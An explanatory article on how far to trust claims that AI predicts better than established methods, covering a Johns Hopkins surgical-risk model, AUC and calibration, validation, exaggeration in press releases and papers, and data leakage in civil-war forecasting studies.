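# How far to trust unpublished and press-release claims that AI predicts better than established methods

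## What it means to say that AI predicts better

A predictive superiority claim is a statement that one method forecasts an outcome more accurately than another on the same task. Hospitals, companies and universities make such claims for AI systems that estimate which patients will deteriorate, which applicants will do well in a job, which students will drop out or which borrowers will default. Organizations usually already forecast these outcomes using clinicians' judgment, structured interviews (which put the same questions to every applicant), school grades or credit scores. The existing method is called the established predictor, or comparator. Many claims first appear in a press release, white paper, blog post, sales document or preprint (a paper that researchers post before a journal has reviewed it). A claim is unvetted until independent experts have examined the evidence for it.

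One such claim is the title of a Technology Networks news article, *AI Predicts Complications From Surgery Better Than Doctors*. The article describes a Johns Hopkins University system that combines an electrocardiogram (ECG) taken before the operation, a routine trace of the heart's electrical activity, with facts from the patient's record. The title doesn't specify which complications, patients or doctors were involved, what "better" means or where the data came from. Harris, Pimpalkar and colleagues (2024) give these details in their preprint, *Risk Prediction for Non-cardiac Surgery Using the 12-Lead Electrocardiogram*, posted in November.

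The models forecast three outcomes: a heart attack in hospital, death in hospital, and a composite of heart attack, stroke and death within 30 days. The patients were 37,060 adults who had major non-cardiac surgery at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, and who had an ECG at least a day beforehand. The models were compared mainly with the Revised Cardiac Risk Index (RCRI), a checklist that gives one point for each of six risk factors, such as a history of heart failure or diabetes that requires insulin. No doctor made a forecast, so the study compares software with a checklist that doctors use, which is a narrower comparison than the title suggests.

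### Ranking people

Harris and colleagues scored both methods by AUC, the usual measure for yes-or-no outcomes in medicine. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In a small invented example, ten patients have surgery and four have a complication. Before the operation, an AI model gives each patient a percentage risk and a simple index gives each a points score.

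| Patient | Model's risk | Index points | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 2 | yes |
| B | 75% | 1 | yes |
| C | 65% | 2 | no |
| D | 55% | 1 | yes |
| E | 40% | 1 | no |
| F | 30% | 0 | no |
| G | 20% | 1 | yes |
| H | 15% | 0 | no |
| I | 10% | 1 | no |
| J | 5% | 0 | no |

Pairing each of the four patients who had a complication with each of the six who did not gives 24 pairs. The model ranks A and B above all six (12 pairs), D above five and G above three. It orders 20 of the 24 pairs correctly, so its AUC is 20/24, or 0.83. The index produces some ties, and each tie counts as half a pair. It ranks A above five patients and level with C, for 5.5 pairs. It ranks B, D and G each above three patients, level with two and below C, for 4 pairs apiece. That makes 17.5 out of 24, or 0.73. The claim that the AI beats the index, 0.83 to 0.73, is therefore true of these ten patients.

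In the Johns Hopkins work, the full system has an AUC of 0.858 for heart attack, against 0.766 for the RCRI, and 0.899 against 0.736 for death in hospital. These figures don't show how much of the lead comes from the ECG. Harris and colleagues also trained a model on a list of chronic illnesses, without the ECG, and it reached 0.834 for death, about three fifths of the way from the RCRI to the full system. A model that used only the ECG scored 0.791 for heart attack, and its lead over the RCRI could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

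No fixed AUC counts as good. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that 0.8 may be high in a field with strong predictors, while 0.6 may be high where prediction is harder. This is one reason a buyer can learn very little from an AUC without a comparator.

### Acting on a prediction

A hospital that wants to act on the risks has to pick a cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom a method flags at that cut-off, and specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag. If the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk of 50% or above, it flags A, B, C and D, catching three of the four complications (75% sensitivity) with one false alarm. If it flags everyone with at least one index point, it catches all four complications with three false alarms, so the index has higher sensitivity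 than the model here, although its AUC is lower.

The same thing happened in Boston. Harris and colleagues flagged patients at a 5% risk for their system and at two points for the RCRI checklist. For heart attack, the system had a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 90%, compared with 71% and 73% for the checklist. In 10,000 such patients, about 160 would have a heart attack. The system would flag about 93 of them and raise about 980 false alarms, while the checklist would flag 113 and raise about 2,700. At these cut-offs, a hospital willing to accept more than about 85 extra false alarms to catch one more heart attack should prefer the checklist. The system has a higher AUC, so a lower cut-off would probably beat the checklist on both sensitivity and specificity. I therefore think the result is due more to the choice of cut-off than to the model. Results at the same cut-offs also vary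 between groups of patients. Among patients from 2017 to 2019, sensitivity was 58% for the system and 48% for the checklist.

Cut-offs also depend on calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five patients given a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. The ten risks in the table add up to 400%, or four expected complications, and four occurred. Halving every risk would keep the patients in the same order, so the AUC would still be 0.83. But the expected number of complications would fall to two, and no patient would reach the 50% cut-off, so sensitivity would fall from 75% to zero.

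A real model can be accurate at some levels of risk and wrong at others. Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients from outside its development data. Its AUC was 0.81 and it predicted the total number of deaths almost exactly, but its predicted risks above 20% were too high. They thought the model might still be useful, because treatment decisions are more likely to depend on risks of around 5 to 10%, where its predictions were accurate.

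Research on hiring and admissions mostly uses a different measure, criterion validity (r), because job performance and grades come in degrees. It is the correlation between a selection score and the later outcome. With an r of 0.3, an applicant who scores one standard deviation above average should on average perform 0.3 standard deviations above the average worker, at about the 62nd percentile. The score then accounts for 9% of the variation in performance (0.3 squared). As a rough comparison with medicine, an r of 0.3 matches an AUC of about 0.67 when half the people have the outcome and scores follow a bell curve in each half. Employers can usually observe performance only among the people they hired, which lowers the measured correlation for whatever they used to choose them (range restriction).

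### Testing on familiar and unfamiliar people

All these numbers depend on who supplied the data. Internal validation means testing a model on held-out data from the same source as its training data. Harris and colleagues divided their patients into ten groups, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and rotated until every group had served as the test. This stops a model from scoring well by memorising its training cases. It does little to guard against data leakage, where the training data contain information that would not be available at the time of a real prediction, because the held-out patients usually carry the same information.

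External validation means testing a finished model on data from other places, times or people. Riley and colleagues stress that the tester applies the model as originally specified, without refitting it. Harris and colleagues did this only in part. They retrained their system on patients from 2008 to 2016 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019 at the same hospital. For heart attack, the system's AUC was 0.865, slightly above the earlier 0.858, but the RCRI's AUC rose more, from 0.766 to 0.827, so the system's lead shrank from 0.092 to 0.038. For the composite outcome, the lead grew from 0.167 to 0.200.

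Applying a model at a different hospital is a harder test. Erdoğan, Yeşil and colleagues (2026), in *External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models*, trained ten machine-learning models to predict heart complications after surgery at one Istanbul hospital and applied them unchanged at another. These were new models built on ordinary clinical data, so the study did not test the Johns Hopkins system. The model with the highest AUC at the second hospital (0.738) was poorly calibrated. Complications occurred in 10% of patients there, compared with 4% at the first hospital, and even the model with the best balance of ranking and calibration underestimated the risk.

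Several of the ten modestly outperformed the RCRI, but none had a statistically significant lead over a newer checklist, the AUB-HAS2 index. A company could therefore have announced that its AI beats the standard score, while a critic could have used the same 378 patients to argue that AI adds nothing over a checklist. The sample is too small to show which is right. Only 38 complications occurred, and the plausible range for the best AUC ran from 0.668 to 0.804, so the study could have missed a real advantage.

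A claim that a model predicts well can be retested in three ways. Reproduction means rerunning the same analysis on the same data to check that the numbers match, which catches errors in code and reporting. Riley and colleagues use "reproducibility" more broadly, for performance in any population similar to the original one. Replication means repeating the study on new data from a similar population, such as the next three years of patients at the same hospital. Transport means testing the finished model in a new setting, such as another country or a different kind of clinic. A model can pass the first two tests and fail the third because the new patients differ or because staff measure and record things differently.

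### The steps of vetting

| Step | What it checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Press release or white paper | Nothing independently; the organisation picks the figures | Everything, often including what the comparator was |
| Preprint | Outsiders can read the methods and spot a weak comparator | Whether any outsider has done so |
| Peer-reviewed paper | A few experts judge the methods and the reasoning | The data and code, which reviewers seldom rerun |
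| External validation | Whether performance holds for other people, places or years | Often the comparator; the developers may also choose the test site |
| Independent comparison | Whether the AI beats the established predictor when outsiders run both on the same people | Whether better forecasts change any decision |
| Trial in use | Whether outcomes improve when people work with the AI | Whether the gain lasts, or carries over to other sites |

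Claims do not have to go through these steps in order, and a hospital can buy a product whose evidence stops at the first. The steps also differ a lot in how much new evidence they add. The Johns Hopkins work went from preprint to the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*, and the journal version reports the same AUC for heart attack, 0.858, from the same Boston hospital. Experts examined the methods during peer review, but no patients were added.

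Few models get much further. *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 10,000 new clinical prediction models a year and describes external validation as relatively rare. Studies of how a model affects patients are rarer still, even for tools in routine use. Si and colleagues and Riley and colleagues both hold that nobody can ever fully validate a model, because populations and medical care keep changing.

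### Four senses of survival

A claim that AI predicts better can survive checking in four senses. The figure survives if the AI's score, such as an AUC of 0.86, is about the same in new data. The ranking survives if the AI still beats the established method, and the margin survives if it does so by about as much as before. The benefit survives if decisions made with the AI turn out better than decisions made with the established method.

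The published figure, the ranking of the two methods and the margin between them can hold up or fail separately. In the Boston patients from 2017 to 2019, the figure and the ranking for heart attack held up, but the margin fell by more than half. In a group of patients whose outcomes are harder to predict, both methods can do worse by a similar amount, so that the published figure fails but the ranking and margin hold. For a hospital deciding whether to replace a checklist, the margin usually matters more than the figure, because the margin is the improvement it would get by switching.

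None of the measures above can establish that a model is better in the sense of bringing more benefit. Si and colleagues give the example of a model that accurately predicts who will develop psychosis. Its preventive value may be small, because few effective preventive treatments exist, though it could still help with planning care. Lack of time can also limit a tool's benefit. General practitioners reported that filling in CanRisk, which predicts the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, took longer than a typical appointment.

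## What changes between the study, the press release and the news

Most people first hear that an AI predicts better than doctors or interviewers from a press release or a news story. By then, an organisation has chosen which result to announce, a press office has worded it, and a journalist has decided how much of that wording to keep. Each step can make the result look stronger, even if the numbers stay the same.

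### Which results an organisation announces

A company that tests its model at ten hospitals can announce the result from the hospital where the model did best, and its press release need not mention the other nine. Even if the company measured that result correctly, it will usually be higher than the model's performance elsewhere. Outsiders can estimate how much higher only if they know how many tests the company ran.

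Trial registries partly show what goes unannounced, because they list trials whether or not results ever appear. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* examines 136 AI trials that finished before 2021, of which 41 (30%) had public results within three years. Earlier research on other trials mostly found higher rates in less time, such as 61% of cancer trials within two years and 46% of trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health within 30 months. Part of the gap may come from reporting rules, which cover many drug trials and publicly funded trials but not much digital health research. The AI rate is similar to that of trials approved by one Spanish hospital's ethics committee, 31% of which disclosed results within three years.

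The 95 missing results were not necessarily bad, since researchers also run out of time or money. But an outsider can't tell, and so can't assume that the 41 public results are typical.

Some companies publish almost nothing. John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, coined the term "stealth research" for medical innovation that companies promote in announcements and the media but not in peer-reviewed papers. His example was Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that had published no peer-reviewed research and later collapsed in a fraud scandal. *Stealth research* (Cristea, Cahan and Ioannidis, 2019) examined 47 health start-ups that had been valued at more than $1 billion. Of the 18 that were still private, 10 had no highly cited papers. Of the 29 that had "exited", mostly by listing on a stock market or selling to a larger company, 12 had none.

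The 18 private companies had 425 papers between them, 34 of them highly cited, according to MedCity News' *Health unicorns’ valuations often outweigh their body of peer-reviewed research, study finds* (2019). Two companies, 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies, produced 196 of the 425, as MedTech Dive reported. Three digital health companies (Outcome Health, GuaHao and Oscar Health) had no papers.

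These counts undermine the idea that investors have already checked the science. Ioannidis told MedCity News that even investors with medical degrees or doctorates may not be able to judge it, because biomedical research is so specialised. But the counts don't show how many of the companies' claims were false. Citations measure attention more than accuracy, and recent papers have had little time to collect them. A health insurer such as Oscar Health has less reason to publish medical research than a company selling a diagnostic test. The sample also covered genomics and drug development as well as AI.

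Companies can also have innocent reasons for not publishing papers. *Voice is the New Blood*, a study of start-ups that use AI to detect illness from people's voices, points out that publishing takes time and money and doesn't seem to raise a company's valuation. Cristea and colleagues accept that start-ups shouldn't divert excessive resources to papers, but they think that companies whose products affect patients' health owe the public more than marketing. They add that patents would still protect the companies' inventions. Companies can also release a preprint alongside their announcement, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it announced that its diagnostic system had outperformed doctors on difficult cases.

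### From the paper to the news story

The best evidence on how wording changes comes from health research in general rather than from AI. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, with the journal papers behind them and the 668 resulting news stories.

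Sumner and colleagues counted a press release as exaggerated if it gave more direct advice than the paper, made causal claims that went beyond the paper's correlations, or drew conclusions about people from research on animals, cells or simulations. For example, a release would count if it announced that wine causes cancer when the paper reported only that wine drinkers had higher cancer rates. The researchers compared each release with its paper even if the paper itself exaggerated, so they think their figures are probably too low.

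Exaggerated advice appeared in 40% of the relevant press releases, exaggerated causal claims in 33%, and exaggerated conclusions about people in 36%. News stories were much more likely to contain exaggeration when the release did. Exaggerated causal claims appeared in about 75 of the 92 stories that followed a release with such a claim (81%), compared with about 30 of the 169 that followed other releases (18%). So roughly 70% of the stories with exaggerated causal claims followed an exaggerated release, and journalists introduced the exaggeration in the other 30%.

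This is itself a correlation. Press officers and journalists may be tempted to exaggerate the same findings, and some of the 75 stories would probably have been exaggerated whatever was in the release. But the gap is large, and journalists under pressure to produce more stories often reuse the text of releases, so copying probably explains most of it.

The team at Cardiff University later repeated the work. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) covers 348 press releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015, and this time two people coded every item. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) applies the original method to 534 press releases about papers in leading journals, including the *Lancet*, *Nature*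 and *Science*.

| Releases studied | Type of claim | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 (Sumner and colleagues) | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | Cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Universities, 2014–15 (Bratton and colleagues) | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
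| | Cause | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| | Animals to people | 21% | 72% | 9% |
| Journals, 2011 (Sumner and colleagues) | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| | Cause | 21% | 80% | 26% |

The result for causal claims is very stable, but the link for advice disappeared in the 2014–15 releases. Bratton and colleagues suspect this is because of how they defined exaggerated advice. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer may add that people shouldn't eat too much of it, and the coding scheme would count that as exaggeration. Exaggerated conclusions about people fell from 36% to 21%, which may reflect an agreement in which UK universities promised to be more open about animal research.

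None of these categories covers claims that one method predicts better than another, so the percentages don't carry over directly to AI. The closest parallel is the move from animals to people, where the release replaces what the researchers tested with what readers care about. The headline about the Johns Hopkins surgery model similarly replaces a checklist with "doctors".

News about AI relies heavily on companies. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes a 2018 study of UK media in which nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of journalists' sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. A later review of 30 studies found that coverage was largely positive. These studies didn't compare articles with the underlying evidence, and a story about a product launch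 can be accurate. Most of the studies also predate the surge in coverage of generative AI. Still, they suggest that a company's account of its own model often reaches readers without much challenge.

### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

The 2014 study found little evidence that exaggeration attracts journalists, though press officers might exaggerate because they expect it to. Among releases with exaggerated advice, 59% led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others. The figures were 57% and 50% for causal claims, and 50% and 43% for conclusions about people. In the later releases, Bratton and colleagues found gaps of 12, 1 and 9 percentage points, respectively. None of the six differences was statistically significant.

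All six comparisons point the same way, however, and some of the confidence intervals extend to a gain of more than 30 points. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because one release can contain more than one type of claim. A Dutch study of 129 university releases, which Bratton and colleagues discuss, found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, with a range of 1.02 to 2.04. Among the journal releases, those with exaggerated advice got less coverage than the rest (34% against 53%), while those with exaggerated causal claims got more (66% against 49%). A modest gain therefore seems plausible, but it is unproven.

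Caveats in press releases don't seem to reduce news coverage much. Sumner and colleagues combined the 996 university and journal releases from 2011 and found caveats in only about 15% of those where one would have been relevant. For explicit advice, 48% of releases with a caveat got coverage, compared with 56% of those without one. The first group had only 29 releases, so the difference could easily be due to chance. When a release did include a caveat, the odds that the news story had one were more than nine times higher. A university press office could therefore probably name the comparator and the test site without losing much coverage, and some journalists would report them.

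This is less clearly true of companies. Universities write press releases mainly for journalists, but a company's announcement also goes straight to customers and investors, so exaggeration might benefit the company even if it had no effect on the press.

### Exaggeration in the paper itself

Checking press releases and news stories only against the paper misses anything the researchers overstated in the paper itself. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) looked for such overstatement, or spin, which they defined as reporting that emphasises the benefit of a treatment, whether on purpose or not. Typical examples are focusing on a favourable subgroup when the main result was not statistically significant, and treating a non-significant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well.

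In a study of 41 randomised trials, most of the spin in press releases and news stories was already in the paper's abstract (the summary at the top). Spin appeared in 17 abstracts, 19 press releases and 21 news stories. Of the 17 trials with spin in the abstract, 16 had the same spin in the release and the news. Of the other 24, only 3 picked up spin in the release, and it then carried through to the news.

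In a larger set of 70 trials with a paper and a release, separate pairs of assessors judged the treatment from one or the other. Assessors who read the full paper thought the treatment beneficial in 54% of trials, while those who read only the release thought so in 79%. The share of trials judged neutral was 26% from the paper and 3% from the release. Assessors who read the release overestimated the benefit in 46% of trials with fewer than 112 patients, compared with 9% of larger trials. Industry funding made no clear difference, and neither did having a press officer write the release. Two reviewers agreed only moderately on what counted as spin, so the spin counts are less certain than they look. The gap between 54% and 79% is harder to dismiss, because the assessors were judging the treatment rather than the wording.

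Medical AI papers have similar problems. In *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, Yuan and Tan looked for spin in the abstracts, results and discussions of 423 studies from 2023 of AI for tasks such as diagnosis, prognosis and estimating risk. They defined spin as making a tool's performance seem more beneficial than it is. In 35% of the studies, the researchers described the AI as better than the comparator. In 56%, the abstract's conclusion focused selectively on significant results, and 71% used strong phrases such as "clearly shows" in the main text.

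Some of these rates are more informative than others. Yuan and Tan found qualifiers such as "might" in 48% of abstracts and counted them as a sign of spin, reasoning that such words hint at more than the evidence supports. The Cardiff team treated "might" as weakening a claim. Strong wording may also be fair if the result is strong. One reviewer collected most of the data, and a second helped only when there was doubt.

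In 24% of the studies, the researchers recommended using AI in clinical practice without externally validating it in the same study. This is the most useful figure because it depends less on judging tone. A press office could describe such a paper accurately and still pass on a recommendation to use AI that the study hadn't tested on patients from elsewhere.

### What peer review changes

Preprints in biology and medicine usually change little before journal publication, which suggests that peer review corrects fewer errors than people often assume. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, compared preprints with their published versions. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 7.2% of papers that were not about COVID-19 and in 17.2% of those that were, and most of the changes left the overall message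 intact. Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles in the biomedical literature*, found that published versions included about 5 percentage points more of the details readers need to judge a paper than the preprints of the same papers did.

Such small changes may mean that many preprints are already sound, or that reviewers miss faults. These comparisons also leave out preprints that never reached a journal, and peer review may have much of its effect by rejecting papers rather than by changing them. A preprint's headline result will probably look much the same if it reaches a journal, as happened with the Johns Hopkins work, so publication alone gives a buyer little reason to trust the figure more.

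*Peer Review*, an overview of the practice, cites a 2003 review by the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that synthesises medical evidence, which found little evidence that peer review ensures the quality of biomedical research. This doesn't show that peer review has no benefit, and researchers have run few randomised trials on the question.

Reviewers seem to miss some things that they could check in public records. When researchers register a trial, they name its primary outcome, the main result they will judge it by. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* covers 27 studies that compared registries with publications. In the median study, 31% of trials had a mismatch in the primary outcome, though the rate varied widely. A study of AI in health care found selective reporting in 53.6% of cases, according to *Discrepancies in reported results between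 trial registries and journal articles* (2025), a summary by EASE, an association of science editors. The summary doesn't give the number of trials behind that percentage, and the two studies may have counted different things, so the figures don't show that AI research is worse.

Journals have also let through a growing number of references to papers that don't exist. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a Columbia University team's analysis of PubMed, the main index of medical research. Fabricated references appeared in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. A fake reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong, and more than 99% of papers had none. But looking up a reference is much easier than rerunning a model, so the trend is a bad sign for how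 well journals do the harder checks.

A growing number of weak papers may make reviewers' work even harder. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp rise over three years in published papers that analyse open-access health datasets, many of them with misleading or biologically implausible findings. Researchers can build a prediction model from such data without recruiting patients, and a paper reporting one can reach a journal without the model being tested on patients from anywhere else.

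## Why reported accuracy comes out too high

A press release can repeat a model's score exactly and still mislead, because the score itself may be too high. Developers usually test their own models. A fair test has to imitate real use, so the model should forecast outcomes for people it didn't train on, using only what staff would know at the time. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) group violations of these conditions into eight types of data leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, which compiles reviews that found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. They define leakage broadly, as any false link between predictors and outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data.

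### Tests that overlap with training

The simplest error is to score the model on the same people it was trained on, whom it may have memorised. Duplicate records cause a milder version of this. If a dataset contains some patients twice and the developers put a random 70% of the records into training, about 70% of the duplicated records in the test set will have a copy in the training set. Oversampling can also create duplicates. When few people have the outcome, developers often copy those cases or generate similar ones to give the model more examples. If they do this before splitting the data, versions of the same person end up in both the training and test sets.

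Choosing the predictors using all the data, including the test cases, is harder to spot. Suppose researchers record 1,000 yes-or-no traits in 40 people, half of whom are ill, and none of the traits is related to the illness. A typical trait will match the diagnosis in about 20 of the 40 people, but with 1,000 traits, about one should match in 30 or more by luck. If the researchers find that trait using all 40 people and then set 12 aside as a test, it will match about 9 of the 12, an apparent accuracy of 75%. If they had chosen a trait using only the other 28 people, it would have matched about 6 of the 12, which is no better than guessing.

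### Predictors that give away the outcome

Reported accuracy can also be too high because a predictor stands in for the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether people took drugs for it. A model with that information partly detects diagnoses doctors have already made. No statistical rule identifies such predictors, because whether one is legitimate depends on what staff would know at the time of the forecast.

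Splitting data at random can leak information from the future, even when every predictor is legitimate. Suppose a lender trains a model on a random sample of its loans from 2005 to 2010 and tests it on the rest. The model will forecast defaults in 2007 after training on loans that failed in the 2008 financial crisis, which a lender using it in 2007 could not have known about. The fix is to train on earlier years and test on later ones, as Harris and colleagues did with their Boston patients.

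### Test people unlike those the tool will meet

In the next group of errors, the test measures accuracy for people other than those the claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images and used images from the same patients for both training and testing. The score therefore applied to patients whose images the model had trained on, while the claim was about new patients.

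Leaving out difficult cases also makes reported accuracy too high. Some research on diagnosing autism, for example, excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to judge. If a model is right about 95% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones, and a fifth of patients are borderline, its accuracy would be 88% in a clinic but 95% in a test that left out the borderline patients.

Accuracy also depends on where a model is tested. Models that detected pneumonia on X-rays from one hospital did worse on X-rays from another because of subtle differences in how the hospitals produced the images. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that even one successful external validation isn't enough to show that a model will work well in the clinic that plans to use it. If a model has been tested at only one hospital, a claimed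 AUC of 0.86 "at our hospital" may be accurate, but claiming the same figure for "surgical patients" in general is a guess.

### The civil-war forecasts

Leakage can also make a new method appear to beat the established one when it doesn't. The clearest case comes from political science, where researchers forecast civil wars from facts such as a country's GDP, poverty rate and whether it is a democracy. The traditional tool is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the predictors into a probability. From 2016, several papers reported far better forecasts from more complex methods, such as random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees.

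Kapoor and Narayanan searched 124 papers and found 12 that forecast civil war, used a separate test set and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, and those were the only four in which they found errors. The four papers, all in leading journals, were by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Wang (2019) and Kaufman and colleagues (2019). *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), an earlier version of Kapoor and Narayanan's paper, gives the scores before and after correction. The table shows these scores for the best model of each kind.

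| Paper | Measure | Reported: complex model | Reported: logistic regression | Corrected: complex model | Corrected: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUC | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | AUC | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% |

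The error in the first paper was in how the researchers filled in missing values (imputation). More than 95% of the values in their test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 predictors were blank in every row. They filled the gaps with software that used the training data together with the test set's actual outcomes. When a test row was a war, the software tended to fill in values typical of wars in the training data, so the random forest was predicting war from values that already reflected the outcome.

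Neither Colaresi and Mahmood nor Wang used that test set, but both reused a training file in which Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in missing values in a similar way. All three papers therefore seemed to support the claim that complex models were better, but they shared a source of error. Wang's paper was a critique of Muchlinski and colleagues, yet neither it nor a second published critique identified the problem.

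Kaufman and colleagues made a different mistake by using all the other variables in a standard dataset as predictors, including other datasets' counts of civil wars in progress. After Kapoor and Narayanan removed these variables, no model beat a rule that predicts whatever happened in the previous year, which was right 97.5% of the time. Kaufman and colleagues' paper also had other examples, which Kapoor and Narayanan did not review.

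Leakage also raised the scores of logistic regression, but in most of these papers it helped the complex models more. For example, the filled-in values for agricultural exports as a share of GDP fell into narrow bands that separated war from peace. A random forest can learn that values within a band indicate peace, but logistic regression can't, because its forecast only rises or only falls as a predictor increases. A buyer who assumes that such errors cancel out when the methods are compared could be badly wrong.

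Kapoor and Narayanan tested the mechanism on simulated data by deleting up to 95% of one predictor's values and filling the gaps with the faulty method. The more values they deleted, the more accurate the model appeared, even though deletion removes real information.

The corrected score of 0.64 in the first row is also weak evidence, because almost all the values in its test set were missing, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't recommend judging any model on such data. The second and third rows are more informative, because 17% to 19% of the values were missing. Kapoor and Narayanan also tried training Wang's models on years before 1988 and testing them on later ones. The best complex model fell to 0.77, while logistic regression scored 0.80. Together, the four corrections leave little sign that complex models have an advantage in this field, though Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such models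 have brought real gains in tasks such as classifying images.

### Picking the best of many models

Even without leakage, a developer who tests many models and reports the best will usually overstate its accuracy. Suppose 20 models all have a true AUC of 0.75, and each is tested on roughly 130 people with the outcome and 130 without. Chance error in a test of this size gives each measured AUC a standard error of about 0.03, so about two thirds of them will fall between 0.72 and 0.78.

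If a developer tests 20 AI models and reports only the best score, that score will probably be too high, because chance raises some scores. Suppose each model has a true AUC of 0.75 and each score has a standard error of 0.03. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the centre, and 1.87 × 0.03 = 0.056, so the best model will show an AUC of about 0.806. An equally good established predictor, tested once, will show 0.75 on average. The AI will therefore appear to lead by 0.056 when its true lead is zero. The excess would be about 0.035 with five models and 0.075 with 100.

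This calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent, but developers test their models on the same people, so an unusually easy group raises every score. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess halves to 0.028. If some models are truly better than others, part of the winner's lead will be real, although its score will still be too high on average. Testing the chosen model once on new people removes the bias.

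The same caution applies to the Istanbul study, which tested ten models on patients from a second hospital. The range around the best AUC, 0.738, implies a standard error of about 0.035. If all ten models were equally good, the highest AUC would be about 0.05 too high if their errors were independent, and perhaps half that when they are tested on the same patients. External validation can therefore overstate a model's accuracy if the developers also use it to choose the best model.

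Researchers can also reanalyse their data for a single model until the result looks good enough, a practice called "hacking". Many describe an AUC above 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 as "good" or "excellent", and White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, suggest that these thresholds become targets. They compared the AUCs in published abstracts with a smooth curve, concluded that some were inflated, and blamed hacking. The distribution of published AUCs can't show which papers involved hacking.

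A choice of analysis can raise reported accuracy without any such intent. Another of the 12 civil-war papers, by Blair and Sambanis (2020), proposed a model with an AUC of 0.85, higher than its rivals. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (2021), Kapoor and Narayanan's first draft, shows that this lead disappears when the AUC is calculated from the model's actual results instead of a smoothed curve fitted to them. The test set contained only 11 outbreaks of war, so the plausible range for the AUC ran from 0.66 to 0.95. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without a significance test or any measure of uncertainty.

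### Why small studies report higher accuracy

Published studies often report lower accuracy when they include more people, although a model should do at least as well when it has more people to learn from. For example, among studies that use brain scans to tell people with Alzheimer's disease or schizophrenia from healthy people, the larger ones tend to report lower accuracy. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) attributes this to repeated use of the same test data and to selective publication, both of which distort the results of small studies more.

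In one model of reported accuracy, true accuracy with *n* people follows the curve A + αn^β, where A is the ceiling and α and β are negative, so accuracy climbs towards the ceiling as *n* grows. Repeatedly adjusting an AI system to the same test data raises its reported accuracy by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and chance error shrinks at the same rate. Teams then publish only results above some bar, which is lower for large studies because researchers are keener to publish them.

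One simulation sets A = 0.78, α = −1.24 and β = −0.76. With 100 people, true accuracy is 74.3%, and reusing the test data adds 4.5 points to the reported figure. If teams publish only results above 80%, which favors lucky results, the published average rises another 4.8 points, to 83.6%. With 1,000 people, true accuracy is 77.3%, reuse adds 1.4 points, and a publication threshold of 75% adds almost nothing, so the published average is 78.8%. Going from 100 to 1,000 people therefore lowers published accuracy by nearly 5 points, even though true accuracy rises by 3.

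Saidi and colleagues then ran the calculation backwards, estimating the ceiling from published results and comparing it with large studies that came out later.

| Condition, compared with healthy people | Estimated ceiling (95% interval) | Accuracy in a later large study | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
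| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

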